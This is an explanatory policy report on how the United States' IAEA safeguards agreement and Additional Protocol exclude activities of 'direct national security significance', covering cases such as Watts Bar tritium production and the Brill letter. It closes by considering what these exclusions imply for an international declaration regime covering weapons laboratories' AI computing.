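# National security exclusions in nuclear-weapon states' IAEA safeguards agreements, and what they imply for weapons laboratories' AI computing

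## Why do nuclear-weapon states accept international inspection at all?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Most of its inspections take place in countries that have promised by treaty never to build a nuclear weapon. The treaty exempts five of its members from this promise: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Each of the five has still signed an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect some of its civil nuclear sites but excludes its military work. The history of these agreements helps explain how the exclusions work and whether the agreements could be a model for other technologies with both civil and military uses, such as the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI).

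### Two classes of state

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Only five countries qualify, with Russia in the place of the former Soviet Union (Reuters, *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, 2026). A country that tested its first bomb later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

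Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. In exchange, Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid the five nuclear-weapon states from continuing to make weapons in the meantime.

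The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states keep the promise in Article II. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the records with what they find and take their own measurements. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, known as containment and surveillance. According to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a synopsis from a US defence programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, the aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

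A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts these checks through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a model called INFCIRC/153. Such an agreement gives the IAEA both "the right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state, according to the agency's *Safeguards agreements*. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind in force in June 2025, and that only three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still lacked a comprehensive one. A breach can lead the IAEA's board to report a state to the UN Security Council. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed that the board report Iran, which according to Reuters would be the first such report on Iran in 20 years.

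Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each accepts them for the "exclusive purpose of verification of the fulfilment of its obligations" under the treaty, and the relevant obligation is not to make nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states never took on that obligation, so inspectors in the United States or China would have no corresponding promise to verify. Article III does not cover the five states' own reactors and fuel plants, but it does restrict their exports. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material there.

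### The complaint of the industrial states

For many years after 1957, there were "no serious proposals" for safeguards in nuclear-weapon states, according to the IAEA's historian David Fischer, cited in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013). Those states already had the bomb, and safeguards were meant to stop others from getting it.

That changed once governments with large civil nuclear industries saw what the NPT would require of them. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the one-sided article on commercial grounds. They feared that inspections would disrupt the running of plants and that inspectors with access to facilities and records would learn trade secrets, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation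 published with the text of the US safeguards agreement. American and British competitors would not bear the same burden. The West Germans also feared that IAEA inspectors from Communist countries would use the job for industrial espionage, according to a declassified paper by the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research.

NATO ambassadors discussed a Soviet draft of Article III on 13 September 1967, according to a declassified negotiating history that the U.S. Department of State released in 2018. The West German and Italian ambassadors both called the draft discriminatory. The West German ambassador found it more objectionable than the American draft, partly because the United States and the United Kingdom had softened the American draft by offering to accept safeguards themselves. Canada's representative said that the Soviet Union was not going to accept inspections at home,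 so Canada would reconsider its own objection if the United States and the United Kingdom publicly undertook to accept safeguards on their peaceful activities.

President Lyndon Johnson announced on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking anyone to accept safeguards that it would refuse for itself. Once safeguards applied under the NPT, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to "all nuclear activities in the United States" except "only those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later. The other three nuclear-weapon states eventually signed agreements too, though Hibbs notes that theirs were narrower in scope. All five are called voluntary offer agreements because the NPT does not require them.

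The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) calls the offer "critical" to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. American officials have an obvious interest in saying so, but Canada's condition of September 1967 also suggests that the offer mattered, as do West Germany's and Japan's public statements stressing the importance of the two offers.

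### What the offers are for

The United States formalised Johnson's offer in an agreement with the IAEA, signed in 1977 and in force since 1980. According to the preamble, the United States made the offer for the purpose of "encouraging widespread adherence to the Treaty", by showing other states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The agreement's purpose must therefore, in the words of the next clause, "differ necessarily" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. According to Hibbs, the preambles of all five voluntary offer agreements present the agreements as a step towards universal acceptance of safeguards.

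The agreements exist to show that burdens are shared and to bring other states in. They are not meant to detect secret weapons work, because a nuclear-weapon state can lawfully do such work in the open. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee said in 2004 that the IAEA understood that the United States kept the right to engage in nuclear weapons activities, and that there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here".

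Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. Under a voluntary offer agreement, the IAEA says, they check that material in the selected facilities remains in peaceful activities and that the state has not withdrawn it from safeguards except as the agreement allows. This exception is wide, since the US agreement lets the government move material from an inspected plant to a military one.

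The choice of plants to inspect also reflects the aim of reassuring commercial competitors. When IAEA members worked out the new safeguards system in 1970 and 1971, they realised that there would be as many eligible facilities in the United States and Britain as in all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed a cheaper course, endorsed by Italy, Japan and West Germany, in which the IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. These criteria would help reassure a Japanese fuel manufacturer that its American rival was inspected too, but they would be a strange way to look for hidden bomb factories. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation also considered it essential that the IAEA use the same procedures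 in an American plant as in a similar plant elsewhere. Without this, the inspections would not have shown that American companies were treated the same as their foreign competitors.

The demonstration has stayed small because of its cost. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American research centre, estimated that safeguarding all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the IAEA's existing work required 8,200. Hibbs, who reports the figures, argues that inspecting one more plant in a nuclear-weapon state usually adds little or nothing to anyone's security. Voluntary offers do have some practical uses. For instance, inspectors work more efficiently if they verify and seal material before a nuclear-weapon state ships it to a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to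 the IAEA's *Legally bound*.

Hibbs argues, however, that safeguards covering every civil site in the five states could give assurance that civil material was not reaching the military. If the five agreed to stop producing material for weapons, the value of inspecting them would be beyond dispute, because inspectors would then have a promise to verify.

As things stand, excluding military sites does little to weaken a voluntary offer. No West German company competed with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, so keeping inspectors out of it gave no American company a commercial advantage. A state could close its entire weapons complex to inspectors and still show that its commercial industry bore the same inspection burden as everyone else's. Commercial industry in the five nuclear-weapon states may not have borne an equal burden in practice, and according to Hibbs,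 some states were still asking the five to open more plants in 2013.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The safeguards of the 1970s had a weakness unrelated to the nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors mainly monitored the places where a government had declared nuclear material. The IAEA had the legal authority to demand "special inspections" elsewhere but hardly ever used it.

Iraq, a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, exploited this. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large network of undeclared nuclear facilities, described in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004). Iraq had experimented with three methods of enriching uranium (concentrating the isotope that a bomb needs), although none had yet produced weapons-usable material. It had also separated small amounts of plutonium and planned a "crash program" to build a bomb from a research reactor's safeguarded uranium.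 Some of the secret work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, very close to a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. Before the war, analysts had thought that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb. David Kay, who led IAEA inspections in Iraq, later told the US Senate that the true figure had been 12 to 18 months.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called for safeguards with "more teeth". Some reforms used powers the IAEA already had, such as taking swipe samples at declared plants to detect traces of undeclared work. Others needed new legal authority, which member states spent several years negotiating. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, a standard supplement to existing safeguards agreements. Hirsch describes it as an effort to turn inspectors "from accountants to detectives".

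The protocol widens what a state must declare. The older agreements dealt with nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Under the protocol a state also provides:

- a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including its use;
- information on uranium mines, and on ores and wastes that the older accounting left out;
- the location and scale of factories that make key equipment, such as rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, even if no nuclear material is present;
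- a general description of fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material.

The second change is complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the routine inspection points. Inspectors can now check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. With this right, they could have entered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. They can also request access to an undeclared location to take environmental samples, but must first give the state a chance to explain. A state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy them at an adjacent location or by other means. The protocol does not permit visits anywhere at any time, and inspectors may not use complementary access "mechanistically or systematically". To give companies some protection, a state can ask for managed access, which might involve shrouding equipment or switching off computers, so long as inspectors can still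 satisfy themselves that there is no undeclared activity.

The draft Model Additional Protocol would require factories that had never handled uranium to report to the IAEA, which revived the dispute of 1967. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft because it would not apply to the United States. According to Hirsch, President Bill Clinton broke the deadlock by committing to apply the new measures in the United States "as fully as possible". The Additional Protocol that the United States signed in 1998 contains the full text of the model and adds an exclusion for activities of "direct national security significance", the phrase Johnson had used three decades earlier.

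The United States accepted more of the Additional Protocol than it had to. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that signs an Additional Protocol must accept every provision of the model, but the IAEA explains that nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee believed that the US signature was a significant factor in many states' early decisions to accept the protocol. By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

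### AI compute and AI declarations

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that hold them. Because chips differ in speed, compute can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing speed. An AI declaration regime would be an international agreement under which states report their AI compute and let others check the reports. At its simplest, each government would list the data centres on its territory, with their operators and the number and type of chips in each. A more demanding version might also require governments to report what work the chips do. Under either version, governments would want to keep inspectors away from the laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons, which also use advanced computers. Johnson's offer avoided this problem by excluding such sites, with little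 loss because the NPT left the United States free to make weapons. But if an AI agreement limited what its members may do with their chips, a member could break those limits at an excluded site, so inspectors would have a reason to look there.

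## How does the US Voluntary Offer Agreement keep weapons facilities off the inspection list?

President Johnson's 1967 offer became a legal agreement, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/288. Under the agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses from it. Any facility the United States leaves off the list stays closed to inspectors, and the agreement does not name the excluded sites.

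### From "all facilities" to a list

In Article 1(a) of the agreement, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States lets the IAEA apply safeguards to nuclear material in "all facilities within the United States", excluding "only those facilities associated with ...". Article 2(a) uses the same words to give the IAEA the right to apply those safeguards.

This exclusion is a little wider than Johnson's because it covers every facility "associated with" the activities, not only the activities themselves. Under that wording, a factory that merely supplies a weapons programme could be excluded even if it does no secret work itself.

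Articles 1(b) and 2(b) narrow the IAEA's right much further. Article 1(b) required the United States to give the IAEA a list of facilities not associated with national security activities when the agreement took effect. It also lets the United States add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". Under Article 2(b), the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect from the "then current list", so it cannot choose one that is not listed.

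According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the United States has "sole authority" to decide which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA has sole authority to choose among them, as long as it helps the government avoid discriminating between similar American companies. The first list of eligible facilities, in December 1980, had more than 200. The IAEA can ask a chosen facility to accept full inspections or, under a protocol attached to the agreement, to provide only design information and accounting reports, with an occasional visit to check the design.

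The definition of "facility" also limits what can be listed. Article 90 restricts the term to reactors, plants that process or store nuclear material, and any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of such material (for plutonium, one kilogram). A building that holds only computers is not a facility under this definition, even inside a weapons laboratory. The United States has therefore never needed the national security exclusion to keep inspectors out of such a building.

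### A phrase without a test

The agreement does not explain what gives an activity "direct national security significance", and the phrase is not among the 19 terms that Article 90 defines. Officials have since tended to repeat the phrase without explaining it. In *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate*, President Carter (1978) asked senators to approve the agreement and described the excluded facilities as "those having direct national security significance". The definition in the Department of Energy's *List of Facilities Eligible for Safeguards* repeats the treaty's words and adds no criteria.

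In theory, the IAEA could contest an American decision to leave a facility off the list. Article 19 provides for consultations on questions of interpretation, and Article 21 lets either side take most disputes to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. The IAEA could argue that Article 2(a) gives it a right to every facility outside the exclusion, so the United States may not leave a purely civil plant off the list. The United States could reply that Article 1(b) lets it change the list as it sees fit and that Article 2(b) limits the IAEA to the current version. The American reading looks stronger. The IAEA also has little reason to start such a dispute, since it has only ever selected a small share of the facilities already on offer.

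In practice, American agencies decide what "direct national security significance" means one facility at a time. According to *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commission nominates a future civil nuclear plant for the list when a company applies to it for a license to build one. Federal agencies then assess whether the plant is associated with activities of direct national security significance. If they find that it is not, the plant goes on the list. Every current NRC licensee is on the list unless the government has designated it as having such activities.

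### Taking back material and facilities

Putting a facility on the list commits the United States to very little, because it can later remove the facility from the list and withdraw the nuclear material from safeguards. Article 1(c) reserves the right to withdraw material, and Article 12 sets out the procedure. To move material from an inspected facility to an American site that is not on the list, the government must notify the IAEA in advance, but it does not have to give a reason or obtain consent. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn.

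Under Article 28, inspectors try to detect withdrawal of nuclear material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". They might catch the government moving plutonium without telling them, but the government would break no term of the agreement if it announced that it was sending the plutonium to a warhead factory. American law is stricter. The Department of Energy's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998) notes that a 1983 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act forbids using commercial reactors' special nuclear material (the American legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium) in nuclear arms.

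Article 34 allows the United States to remove a whole facility from the list "at any time". If the IAEA has already selected the facility for inspection, the government must give advance notice stating the date of removal and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. It may skip the advance notice "in exceptional circumstances", which the article does not define. For a facility that the IAEA has not selected, the notice need only name the facility and the date. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes removal as a remedy for when a facility becomes associated with national security activities, but Article 34 does not require that or any other reason.

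One early removal from the list was unrelated to secrecy. In July 1983 the United States listed a gas centrifuge plant for enriching uranium at Portsmouth, Ohio, and the IAEA selected it for inspection the following month. Inspectors worked there for two years and could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985, and the plant left the list after workers had removed the nuclear material.

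### Why Congress watches additions

Additions are slower because Congress can review them. The Senate approved the agreement unanimously on 2 July 1980 but attached several understandings. Congress must be notified of a proposed addition 60 days in advance and may disapprove it. In September 2020, President Donald Trump delegated to the secretary of state the job of sending Congress the required "notifications and explanations," according to the Federal Register's *Delegation of Authority To Submit to the Congress the Notifications and Explanations* (2020). If Congress does not object, the State Department sends the updated list to the IAEA.

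The Senate also wanted the president to set up arrangements for carrying out the agreement. This led to an interagency steering group chaired by the State Department. In 1994, a committee chaired by the US ambassador to the IAEA took over from it.

Article 34 has no waiting period for removals, unlike additions, presumably because a mistaken removal does much less harm than a mistaken addition. If the government lists a sensitive plant by mistake, foreign inspectors may learn something secret, and that cannot be undone. If it removes a harmless plant by mistake, the IAEA loses one of several hundred places it might have visited, and the government can put the plant back later. The precautions against error therefore protect American secrets much better than they protect the IAEA's access, which suits an agreement meant to reassure foreign competitors.

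### Watts Bar: weapons tritium from a listed power station

The NRC publishes its part of the list. The newest version in the table on its *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* page is from 2018, and the table lists the 2019 update as "Pending approval". The NRC last reviewed the page in December 2020.

The 2018 version of the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* has 249 numbered entries. It lists civil plants broadly, including a five-watt teaching reactor at Idaho State University, the wrecked second reactor at Three Mile Island and several reactors that nobody had started to build. Most entries cover a whole plant without any reservation.

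Entries 105 and 106 are the two reactors at Watts Bar, a power station in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. Neither entry has a reservation, although Watts Bar also makes tritium for nuclear warheads. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's explosive yield. All American warheads need it to work as designed, and the government has to keep replacing it because about 5.5 percent decays each year.

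To make tritium, workers load tritium-producing burnable absorber rods (TPBARs) into the reactor core along with the ordinary fuel. After a fuel cycle of about 18 months, the rods go to the Department of Energy's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where workers extract the tritium. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024) dates production in the first reactor to 2003. The second reactor was due to start only after a refuelling stop in late 2020, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Watts Bar 2 to Start Weapons Tritium Production* (2020), so only one was making tritium when the NRC drew up the 2018 list. Since April 2024, each reactor has been allowed to hold up to 2,496 TPBARs.

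The government stopped making tritium in 1988 and then relied on the supply in retired warheads. It chose to resume production in a commercial reactor mainly because this was cheap and flexible. In 1998 the Department of Energy estimated that using a commercial reactor could cost as little as $613 million over seven years, while a purpose-built particle accelerator would cost $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion over a similar period.

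Tritium falls outside safeguards. Article 90 of the agreement defines nuclear material as "source" or "special fissionable" material, categories that cover uranium, plutonium and thorium. Tritium cannot sustain a chain reaction and belongs to neither category. The IAEA's board can add materials to these categories, but under Article 90 an addition applies in the United States only if the US accepts it.

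American diplomats in Vienna raised the idea of producing tritium in a facility eligible for safeguards with the IAEA before the government made its choice. According to their report, which the 1998 review quotes, the IAEA saw no "legal impediment" and confirmed that neither the material going into the rods nor the tritium coming out would be subject to safeguards. The IAEA's secretariat indicated that the United States would not have to take such a reactor off the list.

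These answers settle what inspectors may measure at Watts Bar, but they do not explain how the station can be on a list of facilities that Article 1(b) describes as "not associated with activities with direct national security significance". On any ordinary reading, making tritium, an essential ingredient of every American warhead, is such an activity.

The 1998 review came close to admitting the difficulty when it discussed another candidate for making tritium, the Fast Flux Test Facility, a Department of Energy research reactor that was already on the list. The review said that if this reactor made tritium, the government could either remove it from the list or keep it as a "unique exception" to the rule that only non-defence facilities belong there. The review recommended keeping a commercial reactor on the list and mentioned no exception. Both reactors would have done the same military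 work, so the difference seems to lie in their official status. The department could easily have declared its own reactor part of the defence complex, whereas a commercial reactor would still be a power station.

Keeping Watts Bar on the list also helped the government answer its critics. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Civilian Nuclear Reactor to Produce Weapons Material* reported critics' complaint that the plan would blur the line between civil and military technology and undermine American non-proliferation policy. The 1998 review replied that the line had "never been absolute". For instance, one reactor built to make weapons plutonium had also supplied steam for generating electricity. The review argued that continued eligibility for inspection would help address the concern, because the IAEA could still check that no plutonium or enriched uranium from the station was going into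 weapons.

Everet Beckner, who ran defence programmes at the National Nuclear Security Administration (the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads), offered another defence. Kucia (2002), in *Tritium Production Licenses Granted to Civilian Power Plants*, quotes him as saying that policy had not shifted, because the tritium would support existing warheads rather than new ones. This does not really answer the complaint, which was about using a civil reactor for weapons at all.

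The Watts Bar case suggests that the United States can choose whether to apply the exclusion, since nobody has forced it to. The government could have removed the station from the list on national security grounds, but it saw more advantage in leaving the station there, and the IAEA did not object.

### Plants that are only partly on the list

The tritium rods are also the reason for an exclusion in entry 160, a Westinghouse factory in South Carolina that makes fuel for power reactors. The United States offers it for inspection "excluding areas associated with the TPBAR project". Inspectors could therefore ask to visit the reactors where the rods spend 18 months, but not the parts of the factory connected with the rods. The list doesn't include a reason for this, but a plausible one is that an inspector counting fuel assemblies at a reactor learns little about the rods, while an inspector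 on the factory floor might learn how they are made.

Entry 161 covers a similar factory in North Carolina, owned by Global Nuclear Fuel, but excludes "laser enrichment development, testing" and related work. Urenco's working centrifuge plant in New Mexico is listed in full as entry 248, so the United States does not exclude enrichment as such.

Nothing in entry 161 connects the laser work with American warheads. The government may have been protecting a technology that other countries could use to make bomb material. If so, it was using "direct national security significance" to cover sensitive civil knowledge as well as military work. The agreement contains no definition that would rule this out.

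White-Horton and Lane report in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a paper from about 2017, that the Westinghouse and Global Nuclear Fuel factories were two of the four NRC-licensed plants the IAEA had selected to send it accounting reports. The carve-outs therefore kept parts of both factories off limits to the IAEA even though it had selected the factories for reporting.

Entry 158, for a third company, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, covers a facility that turns highly enriched uranium into low-enriched material. It does not mention any other work on the site, so a reader cannot tell whether the United States has kept anything back. The Westinghouse entry, by contrast, shows that the factory has closed areas and which project they serve.

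The United States also has protections where it does allow inspections. It can object to individual inspectors, and under Article 8 it can insist that they study especially sensitive design information on American premises instead of taking it to Vienna. The NRC also tells plants to leave classified information out of their answers to the IAEA's design questionnaire.

### Weapons sites on the Department of Energy's part

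The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons complex, has its own, much shorter part of the list. White-Horton and Lane count 29 facilities: six reactors and critical assemblies (small experimental set-ups that sustain a chain reaction), two conversion plants, one fuel fabrication plant and 20 others. The history in their paper shows that the government decides building by building what to list, although they also write that the United States keeps off "any site that has a direct national security significance".

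Several sites with a military role have had a building on the list. In 1993 President Bill Clinton promised to place material that the armed forces no longer needed under IAEA safeguards, to show that the United States was dismantling warheads for good. The Department of Energy then opened particular storage vaults at weapons sites:

- At Rocky Flats in Colorado, inspectors could check stored plutonium until the last of it left in December 2002. The site then came off the list.
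- At Hanford in Washington State, the listed vault also held plutonium. The last inspection took place in September 2007, and the site came off the list in 2010.
- At Y-12 in Tennessee, the vault held highly enriched uranium. The last inspection was in April 2009, and this site also came off the list in 2010.

A privately run plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, which makes fuel for naval reactors, was on the list until June 2006, when it finished diluting 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

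The plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford went to the K-Area vault at the Savannah River Site. The NRC's FAQ page, *IAEA Safeguards*, names the vault as the only American facility under inspection. Inspectors there check that the plutonium stays out of weapons. The rods from Watts Bar also go to Savannah River, where a plant extracts their tritium for weapons. The government avoids any conflict between the two activities by listing the vault on its own rather than the whole site.

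The Department of Energy's *Listing of Defense Nuclear Facilities*, drawn up for a different legal purpose, includes Savannah River, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Oak Ridge also had four entries on the eligible facilities list in about 2017, including a research reactor, so a site can appear on both lists. White-Horton and Lane mention that "various national labs" have entries but name only Oak Ridge, so it is unclear whether any of the weapons laboratories has one. If one does, the entry would probably cover a single building that holds nuclear material, as at Savannah River, and inspectors would have no right to see the rest of the laboratory.

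## How does the exclusion in the US Additional Protocol work, and who decides?

The 1980 agreement covers nuclear material in listed facilities, so it never applied to most of the work at a weapons laboratory. The US Additional Protocol also requires the government to declare fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and weapons laboratories do some of this research for civil purposes. A harmless project at a laboratory may be next door to a secret one, so leaving the whole facility off a list is a clumsy way to protect secrets. The protocol therefore contains an exclusion that the government can apply to a single project, room or document.

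### Refusing access and limiting it

The national security exclusion is in Article 1.b, which requires the United States to apply the whole protocol except where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to places or information connected with them. The 1980 agreement excluded facilities, but Article 1.b also covers information, so the government can use it to refuse to answer a question. It can also admit inspectors to a building but refuse to let them do a particular thing there, such as take a sample.

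Article 1.c offers a milder option, managed access for reasons of national security, which lets the United States admit inspectors to a sensitive place but control what they see. Article 7 lets every state with an Additional Protocol use managed access, but only to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build a bomb, or to meet safety and physical protection rules. Hirsch notes that restrictions under Article 7 must still leave inspectors with credible assurance that nothing is hidden, a limit that Article 1.c does not set.

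| Provision | Who may use it | What it protects | What it permits | Must inspectors still get their assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1.b | The United States | Activities of direct national security significance, and associated locations and information | Leaving things out of the declaration; refusing a visit or an inspection measure | No |
| Article 1.c | The United States | The same | Admitting inspectors under restrictions | The article does not require it |
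| Article 7 | Any state with an Additional Protocol | Commercial secrets, information useful for making bombs, safety and physical protection | Admitting inspectors under restrictions | Yes |

On 12 June 1998, the day they signed the protocol, the United States and the IAEA also signed a subsidiary arrangement, a technical supplement on how to carry out managed access. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, it allows measures such as:

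- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- covering particular pieces of equipment, "such as computers or electronic systems";
- logging off computers and turning off devices that display data;
- restricting the inspectors' instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit;
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the location.

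The Senate later recorded its understanding that these are only examples, so the government may also use other measures. Computers appear twice among the examples, both times as equipment that might show an inspector something secret. Logging them off rarely hinders a nuclear inspector, who is looking for uranium, plutonium or the machines that process them, but it would hinder an inspector trying to find out what the computers were doing.

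### The Brill letter

The exclusion in Article 1.b depends on whether access "would result", but the article does not specify who decides this. American officials usually say that it applies where the United States "decides" that access would expose a secret, but the word "decides" is not in the article. Article 1.a carries over the provisions of the 1980 agreement where they are relevant and compatible, and that agreement has an arbitration clause. The IAEA could therefore argue that a tribunal may hear a dispute about the exclusion.

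The United States rejects any such reading. On 30 April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, to explain how his government would apply the protocol. Brill wrote that decisions about Articles 1.b and 1.c are "a unilateral prerogative of the United States", and that no other party may interpret them or demand a justification. He added that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both articles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the whole letter.

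Brill then said the IAEA should expect the United States to continue to have undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that it might also exclude some activities at civil nuclear sites. The United States would declare only unclassified activities for which it could give inspectors enough access to check its declarations. It would refuse location-specific environmental sampling (taking samples of soil, water or dust from a particular place) at any current or former site of the nuclear weapons production complex.

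The letter also limits the questions that the IAEA may raise. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to visit certain places to resolve doubts about whether a declaration is correct and complete. Brill wrote that the IAEA would judge correctness and completeness "strictly within the context" of civil nuclear activities. Omitting a weapons activity could therefore never make the American declaration incomplete. Instead, he expected the IAEA to seek access in the United States to improve its safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states.

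When the committee asked whether the IAEA had replied, the administration said that it had neither requested nor received a reply, and that there was "no evidence of any negative reaction". Committee staff also asked IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna and found no sign of a negative reaction.

This silence probably shows that the IAEA accepts that the United States has undeclared nuclear activities, since the NPT allows it to have weapons. It is weaker evidence that the IAEA agrees never to question a particular use of the exclusion. In January 2004 Brill sent another letter, which said that visits must respect the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches. Susan Burk, the acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would ratify the protocol only after the IAEA had accepted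 this point. So the government asked for the IAEA's agreement when it thought agreement was necessary. It may have avoided asking about the exclusion because a request would have implied that the IAEA could refuse.

### From the laboratory to the declaration

Within the government, the decision to use the exclusion belongs "solely" to the "affected cognizant Department", meaning the one whose secrets are at risk. For a weapons laboratory, this is usually the Department of Energy. The Department of Defense also has a say, because the laboratories work for it.

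Linton Brooks, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, described the process to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 2004. Laboratory staff draft an entry for each activity the protocol might cover. Security officers who know about the site's secret work check the drafts, and officials at headquarters check them again. The Department of Energy also carries out a vulnerability assessment, which studies what inspectors might learn from a visit. The Department of Defense then reviews these entries before they go to the Department of Commerce, which combines all the agencies' entries into one national declaration. Commerce planned a database tool for agencies to mark activities they wanted to exclude.

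Much of the exclusion happens at this stage, before the IAEA has seen anything. "If DOE cannot provide access, for whatever reason, we will not declare the activity," Brooks said in his written statement. The administration argued that declaring a place and then turning inspectors away would make it harder to persuade other countries to accept Additional Protocols. As a result, the IAEA cannot tell how often the United States has used the exclusion, because an omission looks the same as having nothing to declare.

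The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons, before visiting a declared place. It can visit a research project or a factory only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and the United States expects a chance to answer in writing first. Officials hoped these answers would make most visits unnecessary. Commerce expected no more than a few visits a year to the commercial sites it oversees, and Brooks thought visits to Department of Energy sites would be rare.

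If a written answer does not settle the matter, the government can allow the visit, restrict it under Article 7 or Article 1.c, or refuse it under Article 1.b. Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that any agency with a security interest could invoke the exclusion before or during an inspection, even if another agency was running the visit. The government can also remove a place from the declaration at any time for national security reasons.

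The test the departments apply is secret. The committee asked the administration what "direct national security significance" means in the protocol, which factors would count, and whether the phrase covers only the weapons complex. It also asked what would happen if two agencies disagreed about an inspection, and whether the president could settle the dispute. The published report has "[DELETED]" in place of the answers. The committee did see a classified study of the principles for using the exclusion, but the IAEA cannot check any decision against those principles.

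This process favours exclusion. If inspectors learned a secret, the department that had let them in would take the blame. If the declaration disclosed too little, it would mainly hurt American diplomats trying to persuade other countries to accept the protocol. The published procedure does not give the State Department a veto over another department's use of the exclusion.

### What Congress required

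The Senate approved ratification on 31 March 2004 with two conditions and eight understandings, which the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) sets out. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that several preparations would be complete within 180 days of ratification:

- regulations on the use of the national security exclusion would be in force;
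- managed access would follow guidance agreed between the agencies;
- staff at sensitive declared locations would have had security and counterintelligence training;
- the necessary vulnerability assessments would be finished.

The IAEA would learn what it could ask to visit from the first US declaration, due 180 days after the protocol entered into force, so the conditions were meant to have the protections in place by then.

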